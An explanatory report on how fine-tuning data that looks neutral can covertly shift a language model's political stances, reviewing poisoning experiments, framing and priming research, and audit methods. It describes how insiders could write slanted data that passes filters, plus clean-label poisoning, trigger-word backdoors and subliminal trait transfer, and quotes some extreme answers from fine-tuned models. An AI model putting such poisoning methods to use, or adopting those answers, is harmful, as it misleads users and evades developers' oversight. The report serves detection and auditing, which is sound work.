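# Hidden Value Shifts from Neutral-Looking Fine-Tuning Data: How They Arise and How to Audit for Them

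## What a covert value shift is and how fine-tuning data could cause one

Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further on a smaller dataset, usually to fit it to a task or a house style. It can also shift the political and moral positions the model expresses, sometimes on subjects the dataset never touches. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 questions and answers about economics, all in dry academic prose. The model's answers about criminal justice moved to the right when the economics answers leaned towards free markets, and to the left when they leaned towards redistribution.

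A reviewer who searched those 200 answers for opinions on policing or prisons would have found none. The change is therefore a covert value shift, which is a change of stance caused by training data in which a reviewer sees no opinion on the matter. The term applies whether someone planted the data deliberately or nobody noticed what was in it.

### How fine-tuning changes a model

A language model consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers that turn an input text into a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Fine-tuning by imitation uses prompts paired with example answers. For every token of an example answer, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability that the model gives to that token. In symbols, it minimises −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where x is the prompt and yₜ is the token at position t of the example answer.

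That formula does not confine the change to the topic of the examples. The same weights produce answers about capital gains tax and prison sentences, so fine-tuning on tax examples could also change what the model says about prison sentences. Only an experiment can show whether a particular dataset has such a side effect, and in which direction.

The other common method uses preference pairs: one prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer. Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024), in *PoliTune*, give a sample from a dataset meant to push a model rightwards. The prompt asks how to make sure that sources on geopolitical history are credible. The preferred answer relies on the Heritage Foundation, the Cato Institute, Fox News and Breitbart, and the rejected one on the New York Times, the Washington Post and the BBC. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the training method they used, compares the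 model with a frozen copy of its starting point and minimises

−log σ( β · [ log(p₊/q₊) − log(p₋/q₋) ] )

Here p₊ and p₋ are the model's current probabilities for the preferred and rejected answers, q₊ and q₋ are the frozen copy's probabilities for the same answers, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a setting (0.1 in their case). Training therefore widens the gap between the two answers' probabilities compared with the starting model.

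The political slant in that sample is obvious, but preference pairs can also carry a slant that is harder to notice. Both answers in each pair can be accurate and polite, while the preferred answers mention the cost to taxpayers more often than the rejected ones. A reviewer who reads the answers one at a time will find nothing to object to, because the slant comes from which answers were preferred.

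People write some of this data, and other models write much of it. The model that writes or selects the training data is called the teacher, and the model that trains on it is called the student. Graham and colleagues had a stronger model write the answers in their training data, and Agiza and colleagues used Llama3-70B as the teacher for much smaller students.

How much of the student changes depends on the technique. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, write the result for one weight matrix as

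W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

W₀ is the frozen original, B and A are the trained matrices, the rank r is the number of columns in B and of rows in A, and α is a setting that scales the update. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning trains about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 trains 65,536, or 0.4 per cent of that. The settings matter to an auditor because two people can train the same model on the same file with different settings and get different side effects. Nief and colleagues found that one form of hidden transfer rose and then fell as the rank grew, and disappeared with full fine-tuning.

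### Stance, lean score and shift

A model's stance is the position it expresses on a political or moral question, measured over many answers. Calling it a stance doesn't imply that the model believes anything. Models pick their tokens partly at random, and the same question can get a cautious answer on one run and a blunt one on the next, so a screenshot of a single answer is very weak evidence of a stance.

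The usual way to put a number on it is a lean score, which places one answer on a scale such as left to right. Graham and colleagues had an LLM judge (a language model used to rate or classify text) score each answer, with 0 for the right-wing end and 1 for the left-wing end. They asked each question several times and averaged. The shift is then

Δ = mean lean score after fine-tuning − mean lean score before it

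with the same questions both times.

Suppose a model answers a question about sentencing five times before fine-tuning, and the answers score 0.6, 0.5, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6, with a mean of 0.60. After fine-tuning, the scores are 0.4, 0.5, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4, with a mean of 0.40. The change in the mean, Δ, is −0.20, a move to the right.

Real shifts vary a lot in size. In the criminal justice case, Δ was −0.32 after fine-tuning on the right-leaning economics answers and +0.20 after the left-leaning ones. Graham and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma-3, a smaller open model from Google, whose mean over 400 questions started at 0.582. It fell to 0.543 with the right-leaning data (Δ of roughly −0.04) and rose to 0.668 with the left-leaning data (Δ of roughly +0.09).

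For comparison, Graham and colleagues also wrote a balanced version of the economics answers, which moved Gemma's mean to 0.521, further right than the right-leaning version did. The right-leaning version's Δ of −0.04 therefore looks more like an effect that economics answers in this style have on this model, whatever their slant, than an effect of right-wing slant. Δ measures the shift but doesn't identify its cause. For that, an auditor needs a control dataset that matches the suspect data in format, length and task but lacks the suspected influence.

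(The direction of the scale is a matter of convention, and the conventions clash. Agiza and colleagues scored answers from 0 for strongly left to 20 for strongly right, so a positive shift there is a move to the right.)

### Three ways for data to look neutral

Neutral-looking data are examples that a reader or a filter would pass as free of opinion on the topics later affected. The same data can be opinionated on other topics. One of the right-leaning economics answers, for example, argues that taxes on capital income and corporate profits carry especially large efficiency costs. These answers look neutral on crime, so they would be a hidden cause of a shift in the model's views on crime, but not of a shift in its views on tax.

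Some data look neutral because they only correlate with an outlook. A preference for country music over hip-hop is not a political opinion, though in the United States it correlates with some. Graham and colleagues built datasets of this sort from musical preferences. Such correlations do not always carry over into a model, however. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one copy of a Qwen model to favour "coastal" teams and another to favour "southern" ones, then asked both how much they agreed with political statements on nine questions fixed in advance. Some answers changed, but the two copies mostly resembled each other and did not split into a liberal and a conservative one.

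Defensible content with a consistent slant is harder to argue about. In the right-leaning economics dataset, the answer on what makes a good tax base discusses distortion, avoidance and administrative cost. In the left-leaning dataset, it discusses the concentration of wealth and the returns to enforcement. An economist could defend either answer. The slant shows only across many answers, in which considerations recur and which never appear. Reviewers will also disagree about where this category ends. Graham and colleagues include 50 workplace-advice answers in which, they say, any slant is incidental to the task. One of those answers says that orders to return to the office tend to be about "control and real estate", which many reviewers would flag.

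Some data have no readable meaning, so reading them more carefully cannot help. In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a teacher model's trait from data whose content has no visible relation to that trait. In the version that Nief and colleagues studied, the data were lists of three-digit numbers, filtered to remove everything except digits and separators. The traits they tested were favourite animals, trees and bands, which are quite different from a position on immigration.

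### Who could cause a shift, and what an auditor can see

Four sorts of people are in a position to cause a covert value shift, and they control rather different things.

| Who | What they control | What they do not control | What an auditor can usually see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data contractor | The wording of answers, or the choice between two answers | The rest of the dataset and the training settings | Data and weights, if the developer cooperates |
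| Author of a public dataset | Everything in the file | Who uses it, and what they filter out or mix in | The data; often not which models trained on it |
| Customer of a fine-tuning service | The whole dataset and a few settings | The starting model, the provider's checks and the training code | Data and answers with the customer's help; only answers without it |
| Developer who intends nothing | Nearly everything | What annotators and teacher models bring along unnoticed | Everything from inside the company; only answers from outside |

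The contractor is best placed to cause a shift deliberately. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, point out that most of the data used after a model's initial training comes from private sources, so an attacker generally needs inside access to tamper with it. They also think it likely that developers vet this data less strictly than text from the open web, because companies trust their own suppliers more than strangers. An insider can also study the filters and write data that passes them.

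An attacker who publishes text and hopes it will be used for training has much weaker control. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), which covers the initial training of models on web text, describes this attacker's influence as "indirect and probabilistic". The attacker writes the pages, but someone else decides which ones enter the training set. The author of a ready-made fine-tuning dataset has more control, since people tend to download such a file whole, but still depends on a developer choosing to use it.

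With a fine-tuning service, the customer uploads examples and the provider trains the model on its own machines. Graham and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 this way, and their economics data passed moderation. The customer never receives the weights, and as Nief and colleagues note, OpenAI gives no details of its fine-tuning procedure. An auditor may therefore have the whole dataset and still not know exactly how the provider trained the model on it.

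A developer may cause a value shift without intending to. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports that the political behaviour of models correlates highly with the political content of their training data. A correlation across existing models cannot show that any particular dataset caused any particular stance, but it does make accident a serious possible explanation when an audit finds a shift.

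Kristina Lerman, a computer scientist who worked on the early experiments described below, named political parties, activists and companies as groups that might shift a model's values on purpose (Blumenthal, 2024, *How easy is it to get AIs to talk like a partisan?*). Banerjee and Aarne list nation-states first and exclude attackers seeking money, because they consider the return too small for the technical effort. The lists differ because Banerjee and Aarne have the most advanced models in mind, where an attacker must first get past a laboratory's defences. A company doesn't face that obstacle when it fine-tunes its own shopping assistant.

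The same 200 answers would produce the same value shift Δ whether a propagandist or a busy employee had collected them. A data audit can therefore establish the effect, but assigning blame requires records of who supplied which answers and when.

How an auditor can test for a shift depends on what they have access to. With the fine-tuning data, an auditor can read it, count things in it and train a test model on it. With the weights, an auditor can also compare the model's activations (the numbers inside it that represent an input as the model processes it) before and after fine-tuning. An auditor who can see only the model's answers is limited to asking it questions, and can't even measure Δ unless the starting model is still available to answer the same questions.

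### How it differs from other data poisoning

Data poisoning is the deliberate addition, alteration or selection of training data to give a model a property that its developer does not want. A covert value shift can result from poisoning or from an accident. The closest category in the taxonomy of attacks by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, is clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker does not control the labels of the poisoned examples, so the labels can all be correct. This category fits only loosely, because someone who writes neutral-looking answers controls every word of them but does not need to write anything wrong.

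That already distinguishes the problem from planting false statements, which a fact-checker can catch one at a time. False data can also have side effects that reveal it. Graham and colleagues also trained a model on plainly wrong food-safety advice, and its accuracy on a school mathematics test fell by 16 percentage points. The economics models' accuracy stayed within one point of the original model's.

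A backdoor is a trained behaviour that appears only when a particular cue is present, so a test without the cue finds nothing. An ordinary value shift needs no cue. Banerjee and Aarne rank systematic political bias as the least worrying way to subvert a model because it shows up consistently and an evaluator can uncover it by prompting the model repeatedly on sensitive topics. They are probably right about large shifts on familiar topics. Repeated prompting is less likely to reveal a shift that is small, or one on a topic that nobody thought to ask about, a limit that Graham and colleagues admit in their own test. Banerjee and Aarne also concede that tracing a bias back to particular training examples is harder than detecting it. A value shift can also be a backdoor, and *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov and colleagues, 2026) tested hidden preferences that a trigger word switches on.

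The first studies used openly partisan training data. In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 on about 1,000 left-leaning or right-leaning answers on a single topic, after removing questions that touched the other topics under test. The models' answers on those other topics shifted too. In Llama-2, 100 examples were enough on two of three topics, and so was a share of about 2 per cent in an otherwise general dataset. The training answers avoided political labels, but an annotator who checked 180 of them saw a lean in 156. Agiza and colleagues trained Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B on material derived from Truth Social and from political forums on Reddit, and shifted them right and left as intended. Their lean scores rest on five prompts about parties, politicians and the model's own ideology (two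 of the five are identical as printed), so they show that partisan data makes a model partisan but provide little evidence about spread to other subjects. The spread that Chen and colleagues found raised the question of whether the data has to be partisan at all.

### The order of an audit

Before training, the auditor questions the starting model to record its stances, because Δ is measured against them and the provider may later withdraw that version. The auditor then screens the dataset and forecasts what it would teach, for instance by few-shot prompting, which means showing the model several examples in its prompt without changing its weights. After training, the auditor asks the new model the same questions, along with others far from the dataset's subject. If the shift is larger than noise can explain, the auditor finds the examples responsible, repairs the model and reports the result.

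## What framing and priming do to people, and how far the comparison holds

Psychologists have tested for decades whether wording that states no opinion can change people's answers. Framing means describing the same facts in different words, such as a 90 per cent survival rate instead of a 10 per cent death rate. Priming means exposing someone to a word, image or idea that then changes their response to something else. Both resemble what a slanted but opinion-free dataset might do to a model. Some of these effects have replicated very reliably, but others disappeared when groups of laboratories tried to reproduce them, so the strength of the comparison depends on the evidence for the particular effect.

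Researchers usually measure the size of an effect with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' means divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores). By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 is a large one.

### The same facts in different words

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease that threatened to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would certainly save 200 people and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 per cent chose the certain option. Another group of 155 chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would certainly die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance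 that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent of this group chose the certain option.

Their explanation, prospect theory, is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further life adds a little less than the one before. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, gives the standard formula: a gain of x is worth x^0.88 and a loss of x is worth −2.25 · x^0.88. Saving 200 people for certain then scores 200^0.88, about 106, while the gamble scores a third of 600^0.88, about 93, so the certain option wins. In the version about deaths, the certain option scores about −439 and the gamble about −418, so the gamble wins. (This leaves out the theory's adjustment for how people weigh probabilities.)

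The framing effect has replicated at roughly half its original size. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, a project known as Many Labs, ran the problem on 36 samples totaling more than 6,000 people and got a d of 0.60, against 1.13 in the original. Kühberger also cites a survey of over 100,000 people in 49 countries with an effect of about the same size. The effect disappeared in one variation, where the certain option read "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die", although Kühberger points out that either the extra word or the extra number could be responsible.

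The disease problem is a special case because its two versions are logically equivalent. Researchers call this equivalency framing and distinguish it from emphasis framing, which stresses different considerations about one subject. For example, government help for the poor can be presented as a humanitarian act or as a spending problem, which are different facts about it. The economics answers that Graham and colleagues used for fine-tuning are much closer to emphasis framing, since the two sets stressed different considerations. The disease problem's good record therefore does not automatically extend to them. Results vary even within equivalency framing. Kühberger reports effects of only about 0.10 for messages that stress either the benefits of acting or the costs of not acting.

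Metaphors are a harder case. In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Thibodeau and Boroditsky gave people a short report on rising crime in an invented city. In one version of the experiment, the reports differed by a single word, describing crime as either a "beast" or a "virus" ravaging the city. Of those who read "beast", 71 per cent proposed more enforcement, such as policing and prisons, compared with 54 per cent of those who read "virus". The same researchers ran four more experiments for *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013) and reported that the metaphor influenced even people who could not remember which one they had read.

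Other researchers did not find this effect. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning* (2014) added a version of the report with no metaphor, and in two of its four experiments it also recorded people's preferences before they read anything. Reading any version made people favour enforcement more, and the metaphor made no detectable difference. Without a neutral version for comparison, the effect of reading about a subject can be mistaken for an effect of slant. The balanced economics answers, for example, also moved Gemma to the right.

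### Exposure that has nothing to do with the question

The classic priming experiments used scrambled sentences. Bargh, Chen and Burrows (1996), in *Automaticity of Social Behavior*, gave students 30 sets of five words and asked them to make a four-word sentence from each. For 34 students, half the sets contained rude, polite or neutral words, depending on the group. Each student then had to fetch the next task from an experimenter who was busy talking to someone else. Those who had unscrambled rude words interrupted after 326 seconds on average, against 519 seconds for neutral words and 558 for polite ones. (21 of the 34 never interrupted within the ten-minute limit, so the averages depend heavily on that limit.)

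The more famous experiment used words associated with old age, such as "Florida", "bingo" and "retired", but none about slowness. Among thirty students, those who had seen these words took 8.28 seconds on average to walk 9.75 metres down a corridor, compared with 7.30 seconds for the rest. A repeat with another thirty students gave 8.20 and 7.23 seconds. These are large effects for a word puzzle, with Cohen's d at 1.04 and 0.79 according to Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026), a critical history of the finding.

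Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, repeated the experiment with 120 Belgian students and replaced the stopwatch with hidden infrared sensors. The two groups took practically the same time to walk the distance, 6.27 and 6.39 seconds. They then ran 50 more students with ten experimenters, telling half of the experimenters to expect slower walking after the old-age words and half to expect faster walking. The sensors recorded slower walking only where the experimenter expected it. Experimenters who expected faster walking also recorded it with their stopwatches, though the sensors found no difference. Bargh and colleagues reported that their experimenter picked the word packets at random without knowing which was which, so expectations may not explain the 1996 result, but the second experiment shows that an experimenter's knowledge of the hypothesis is enough to produce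 it.

In a related experiment in 1979, Srull and Wyer had people unscramble mostly hostile sentences and then judge an ambiguous character called Donald. These people rated him about 3 points more hostile on a 0-to-10 scale than people who had unscrambled mostly neutral sentences. McCarthy and colleagues repeated this in 26 laboratories with 7,373 people for the *Registered Replication Report on Srull and Wyer (1979)* (2018) and found a difference of 0.08 points. Some critics blamed the small difference on the distracting lecture halls. McCarthy, Gervais and colleagues therefore used quiet rooms in 29 laboratories for *A Multi-Site Collaborative Study of the Hostile Priming Effect* (2021), and let each laboratory write sentences suited to its own participants. The effects were 0.09 with the standard sentences and 0.05 with the local ones, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

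Many Labs allows a cleaner comparison because the same participants took all the tests. These six tests are the most relevant to political opinions or question wording.

| What differed between the groups | Original d | Many Labs d | Samples with a significant effect in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease outcomes worded as lives saved or as deaths | 1.13 | 0.60 | 86% |
| Whether to "allow" or to "forbid" speeches against democracy | 0.65 | 1.96 | 97% |
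| Answer options that ran from low or from high amounts of television | 0.50 | 0.49 | 67% |
| A quotation credited to a liked or a disliked figure | not available | 0.32 | 47% |
| An American flag in photographs seen before questions on political issues | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0% |
| A faint picture of banknotes behind the page, before questions about the social system | 0.80 | −0.02 | 3% |

The effects that lasted all came from changes to the question, its answer options or the statement people were judging. The flag and the banknotes were incidental, and their effects went away. Six effects are too few to establish a general rule, but the failures of the scrambled-sentence experiments fit the same pattern.

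Defenders of priming can point to meta-analyses. *On Priming Action*, by Weingarten, Chen and colleagues, combined 133 studies of incidentally presented words and found an average effect of roughly d = 0.33 to 0.35. *Priming Behavior*, by Dai and colleagues (2023), combined 351 studies and found 0.37. However, an average of published studies omits the results that journals left out, and both teams had to rely on statistical corrections for that. Replication Index notes that the preregistered studies in Dai and colleagues' collection, those with plans fixed in advance, average 0.02. The preregistered figure deserves more weight because it depends much less on guesses about missing failures.

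### Liking by association, in people and in text

Evaluative conditioning pairs a neutral thing with something people already like or dislike. In an example from *A conditional judgment procedure for probing evaluative conditioning effects* (Stahl, Bena and colleagues, 2023), people may like an unfamiliar soda brand more after seeing it next to a pleasant picture. Of the human effects in this section, this one seems most like training, because repeated pairings leave people with a preference.

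The general effect is well supported. Hofmann, De Houwer and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluative Conditioning in Humans*, found an average effect of d = 0.52 across more than 200 studies, with larger effects in people who had noticed the pairings. But the effect doesn't always appear. *Modulation of the N170 with Classical Conditioning* (2016) found almost no change in pleasantness ratings in two experiments, and suggests that participants may not have noticed the pairings.

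Whether such pairing works on people who haven't noticed it is much less certain. In Olson and Fazio's well-known 2001 test, people watched a stream of images for a target while cartoon characters appeared beside pleasant or unpleasant words and pictures. Moran, Hughes and colleagues repeated the test with 1,478 people in *Incidental Attitude Formation via the Surveillance Task* (2021). They found a small effect when they excluded "aware" participants by the original rule, but no effect under three other rules for deciding who was aware.

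Ordinary text contains pairings too. Software can represent each word as a vector, a list of numbers computed from the words that tend to appear near it. Words that keep similar company get vectors that point in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures this, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for no relation. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics Derived Automatically from Language Corpora Contain Human-like Biases*, used these vectors to build a word-embedding association test. It compares two sets of target words, X and Y, by their closeness to two sets of attribute words, A and B. Each target word w gets a score

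s(w) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

and the effect size is

d = [ mean of s over X − mean of s over Y ] / standard deviation of s over all words in X and Y

Take two flowers as X, two insects as Y, pleasant words as A and unpleasant words as B, with made-up similarities:

| Word | Mean similarity to pleasant words | Mean similarity to unpleasant words | s |
|---|---|---|---|
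| rose | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| tulip | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| wasp | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| moth | 0.15 | 0.25 | −0.10 |

The flowers average 0.15 and the insects −0.15, a difference of 0.30. The four scores have a standard deviation of 0.18, so d is about 1.6. Four words can be split into two labelled pairs in only six ways, and one of those splits must give the largest difference, so even a d this large has a 1 in 6 chance of coming from a random split. Caliskan and colleagues ran the same kind of check on much longer lists.

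In word vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web text, flower names were closer to pleasant words than insect names were (d = 1.50), and European American first names were closer than African American ones (d = 1.41). These figures use the standard deviation across words, not people, so they aren't comparable with those from the psychology experiments. This can happen without any page stating that one group of names is nicer than another. The association comes from which words appear together across millions of pages, so a reviewer who reads the pages one by one won't see it.

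This makes it plausible that text without opinions can give a model an attitude, but it doesn't show that a small fine-tuning set can do so. Two hundred answers are tiny compared with 840 billion tokens, and they probably bring out associations the model already has more than they build new ones. A close association between words also doesn't amount to a stance.

### Contested words and loaded premises in a prompt

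*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to a framing experiment on models. It varied the wording of political questions in the prompt and tested ten models on ten contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. Some pairs of questions differed only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Others differed in their premises. For example, one question about immigration might mention pressure on public services, and the other the contribution to economic growth. The models answered each question on a five-point scale and in free text, and three LLM judges scored the free text on the same scale.

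Contested terms produced an average gap of 0.74 points between the two versions, and loaded premises produced a gap of 1.14. In both cases the answers moved towards the side that the wording implied. Changing the terms alone made the seven open-weight models switch sides in 16.9 per cent of pairs, and the three closed models in 4.2 per cent. The closed models varied widely. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9 per cent of pairs, and Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in less than 1 per cent. The average gap from contested terms also varied by topic, and was 1.10 points on Gaza and 0.28 on immigration.

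The result for contested terms is the stronger of the two, because the rest of the question stayed the same. But as Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge, "illegal" and "undocumented" carry different implications, so even this is not equivalency framing in the strict sense. The multiple-choice premise questions are further from it. A model can agree that immigration strains public services and also that it helps the economy without contradicting itself, but the scoring would count this as a gap. The free-text figures also vary with the judge. Among the open-weight models, the share of reversals from contested terms ranged from 7.8 to 20.5 per cent, depending on which judge did the scoring.

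They also placed a short biography of the user before neutrally worded survey questions. Answers to users described as liberal and users described as conservative differed by 0.61 to 1.48 points, depending on the model. Race, gender, age and education had small and inconsistent effects, although all of them correlate with politics among real voters. The prompted models therefore responded far more to a stated outlook than to hints of one. Training on lists of team names also relies on hints, but it changes the model's weights, so its effects could differ.

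### Prompts pass and weights stay

A model with weights W gives an answer y to a prompt x with probability p(y | x, W). Every effect in *Framing the Narrative* comes from changing x while W stays fixed. The effect disappears in a new conversation with neutral wording. Fine-tuning replaces W with W′, so the change persists in every later conversation, including those with users who never see the training data. Human framing and priming are like a change to the prompt. Bargh and colleagues measured how fast students walked as they left the room after a task containing words such as "bingo", and nobody supposes that the words slowed them permanently.

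Training on framed answers also makes a model more likely to produce that wording itself, whereas the people in the Addison study read about a beast and then gave their own views. A model trained on answers that use the phrase "illegal immigrants" may well start to use it too. We can only tell whether its position on asylum has also changed by checking its answers.

The word "covert" can also mislead. In priming studies, the participant whose behaviour is supposed to change fails to notice the influence, whereas in a covert value shift the person who fails to notice is the reviewer of the data. Evidence about unconscious influence in people is therefore little help in judging whether a dataset can get past a reviewer, and even less in predicting what the dataset would do to a model.

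For an auditor, the human experiments are most useful for suggesting what to check and how. They give reasons to check whether a dataset consistently uses one side's terms, describes drawbacks as losses and benefits as gains, or attributes the same sort of claim to admired or despised sources. They also show the value of comparing matched versions, including a neutral one, and of using scorers who don't know which model wrote which answer. The test questions need to be worded with the same care. A gap of 0.74 points is nearly a fifth of the full range of a five-point scale. The shifts in Gemma that Graham and colleagues measured with slanted answers were under a tenth of their scale, so rewording a few questions between the first test and the second could easily hide a shift of that size.

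Effect sizes from psychology can't be converted into a Δ for a fine-tuned model. The disease problem's solid effect size of 0.60 doesn't show that a dataset full of gains and losses is dangerous, and the failure of word priming to replicate doesn't show that a dataset of word lists is safe. In experiments by Nief and colleagues, student models picked up a teacher model's favourite animal from lists of three-digit numbers, which would not influence any human reader.

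## Lists, topics and writing styles that imply a political outlook

Most fine-tuning data is ordinary prose that a reviewer can read, unlike lists of three-digit numbers. Graham and colleagues ran the largest set of experiments on neutral-looking prose, training 22 versions of GPT-4.1 on small files about economics, music, food safety, office life and dietary supplements.

### What the files contained

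The right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced economics files share the same 200 questions. Graham and colleagues used keyword filters and manual review to check that the answers kept to economics. To separate the effects of content and tone, they also made a second version of each file that kept the content but changed the academic prose to ChatGPT's friendly tone. A smaller business file has 62 questions on topics such as portfolio allocation, revenue forecasting and pricing, again with answers leaning each way.

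One pair of music files has 100 casual questions about artists, genres and memories. The answers in one file suit a conservative, working-class American who prefers country, and those in the other suit a progressive who listens to pop, indie and hip-hop. Another pair has 150 questions about musical taste itself, with answers that are snobbish about classical music in one file and welcoming to all music in the other.

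Some of these files are much more neutral than others. The economics answers are measured in tone but take sides on taxes. The country-music file recommends songs for children with "lyrics that aren't filthy", a mild moral judgement. The 50 workplace answers are the least neutral. When a manager reports that older staff object to a colleague's pronouns, the answer calls correct pronouns "a baseline expectation of respect". Another treats women's higher resignation rate as proof of a systemic problem. Anyone who follows American politics could identify the author's political outlook from a few of these answers. The business file and the files on musical taste come closest to containing no political opinions.

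### How far the models moved

Graham and colleagues trained every version of GPT-4.1 the same way, with four passes through the file, one example at a time, and a learning-rate multiplier of 2 (which makes each adjustment larger). They then asked questions in ten areas outside the training topics, including criminal justice, the environment, personal relationships and history before 1900. GPT-4.1 also judged the answers. A negative shift means a move to the political right.

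| Training data | Examples | Mean shift over ten areas | Extreme answers to open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics, right-leaning | 200 | −0.19 | 28% |
| Economics, left-leaning | 200 | +0.17 | 1% |
| Economics, balanced | 200 | −0.05 | 0% |
| Business, right-leaning | 62 | −0.14 | 8% |
| Business, left-leaning | 62 | +0.13 | 0% |
| Country-music fan | 100 | −0.22 | 51% |
| Pop and hip-hop fan | 100 | +0.15 | 6% |
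| Classical-music snob | 150 | −0.03 | 7% |
| Open to all music | 150 | +0.16 | 0% |
| Workplace advice | 50 | +0.15 | 0% |

(The shifts for music and for balanced economics are averages of the ten areas' separate results.)

Fine-tuning on the economics files shifted answers in all ten areas in the expected direction. Answers to 46 questions about hobbies, games and practical skills barely changed, so fine-tuning did not simply push every answer along the scale. The business files produced about three quarters of the full economics effect. This is the most worrying result for an ordinary company, which might well train a model on answers about pricing and not think to test its answers about prisons.

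The workplace file's +0.15 is about 90 per cent of the left-leaning economics file's +0.17. A repeat measurement of the left-leaning economics model averages +0.19, which would lower the figure to 77 per cent. Either way, the workplace result is weak evidence about hidden slant, because the slant in that file is easy to see.

Tone also affected how far the model moved. In one set of measurements using the same content in both tones, the right-leaning economics file moved the model by an average of −0.13 in a ChatGPT tone and −0.20 in an academic tone, while the left-leaning file moved it by +0.16 and +0.19. An auditor who checks only a file's arguments would therefore miss part of what determines its effect.

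The balanced file is harder to interpret. It moved all ten areas slightly to the right, and Graham and colleagues conclude that balanced economics still has right-wing implications relative to GPT-4.1's starting point. But the model could also have moved this way by learning to weigh both sides of everything, without acquiring any right-wing ideas. On held-out economics questions, its score went from 0.54, slightly left of centre, to 0.50, the exact midpoint of the scale. The average score is consistent with both explanations, but the balanced model is still a better baseline than the original one. Measured against it, the right-leaning shift shrinks from −0.20 to −0.15 and the left-leaning one grows from +0.19 to +0.25.

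### Extreme answers to open questions

Because an average can hide a few very bad answers, Graham and colleagues asked each model eight open questions, such as "What do you think about immigrants?", and sampled 20 answers to each. A judge marked every answer as extreme or not. The original GPT-4.1 gave no extreme answers in 160 attempts. The right-leaning economics model gave extreme answers 28 per cent of the time, and the country-music model did so 51 per cent of the time. When asked about Black people, the economics model attributed remaining disparities mainly to "differences in acquired skills and preferences".

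The 28 per cent figure averages very different rates, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 7 to 48 per cent. The economics model gave extreme answers to 70 per cent of the questions about Jewish people and to none of those about gay marriage or women in leadership. The average also depends on what the judge counts as extreme. One output that Graham and colleagues print as extreme is a claim that low-skilled immigration lowers native workers' wages and costs the state money for decades. Many mainstream politicians make the same claim. Other printed answers, on race and intelligence, are extreme by almost anyone's standard, and a manual review of the flagged answers largely confirmed the judge's ratings.

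The left-leaning models look much safer here, but that may be because most of the questions name an ethnic or social group. Questions about landlords are more likely to reveal left-wing extremity. When Graham and colleagues asked about a landlord living off inherited property, the pop and hip-hop model called him "mostly a parasite".

Tone affected the rate of extreme answers even more than it affected the averages. When the right-leaning economics answers were in a ChatGPT tone, that rate fell from 28 to 2 per cent.

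Apart from any political slant, fine-tuning on these files seems to have made the models more willing to argue whatever a leading question suggested. On 85 prompts that probe for hard-right views, many of them leading, the right-leaning economics model's extremity score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. On 85 similar prompts for hard-left views, it rose from 0.11 to 0.31. The balanced model's scores also rose, to 0.28 on the hard-right prompts and 0.22 on the hard-left ones.

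### A smaller model and a survey

The balanced economics file's effect on Gemma-3 already cast doubt on the small rightward shift that the LLM judge found after training on right-leaning economics. Training on 100 accurate answers about food safety, which aren't conservative in content, moved Gemma's political score to the right by almost as much (−0.03). Some of the rightward shift must therefore come from training on short factual prose of any kind.

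Graham and colleagues got clearer results from a test without a judge. They turned 159 questions into a choice between a left-wing and a right-wing option and counted how often the model picked each. The original Gemma chose the left-wing option 38.6 per cent of the time. This rose to 45.5 per cent after fine-tuning on left-leaning economics, and fell to 32.1 per cent after balanced economics, 20.7 per cent after right-leaning economics and 12.2 per cent after country music. So the right-leaning file did have an effect of its own on Gemma, which the scored answers did not show. The shifts were larger with more passes through the file and with a higher LoRA rank.

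GPT-4.1 was also tested on OpinionsQA, a benchmark of 1,506 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys of Americans. For each question, the benchmark compares the model's probabilities for the options with the shares of Democrats or Republicans who chose them. Closeness to a group is 1 minus the average distance between the two distributions, and the partisan score is closeness to Democrats minus closeness to Republicans. The score was +0.047 before fine-tuning, +0.008 after fine-tuning on right-leaning economics and +0.072 after left-leaning economics. Only fine-tuning on country music clearly moved the model to the Republican side, with a score of −0.058.

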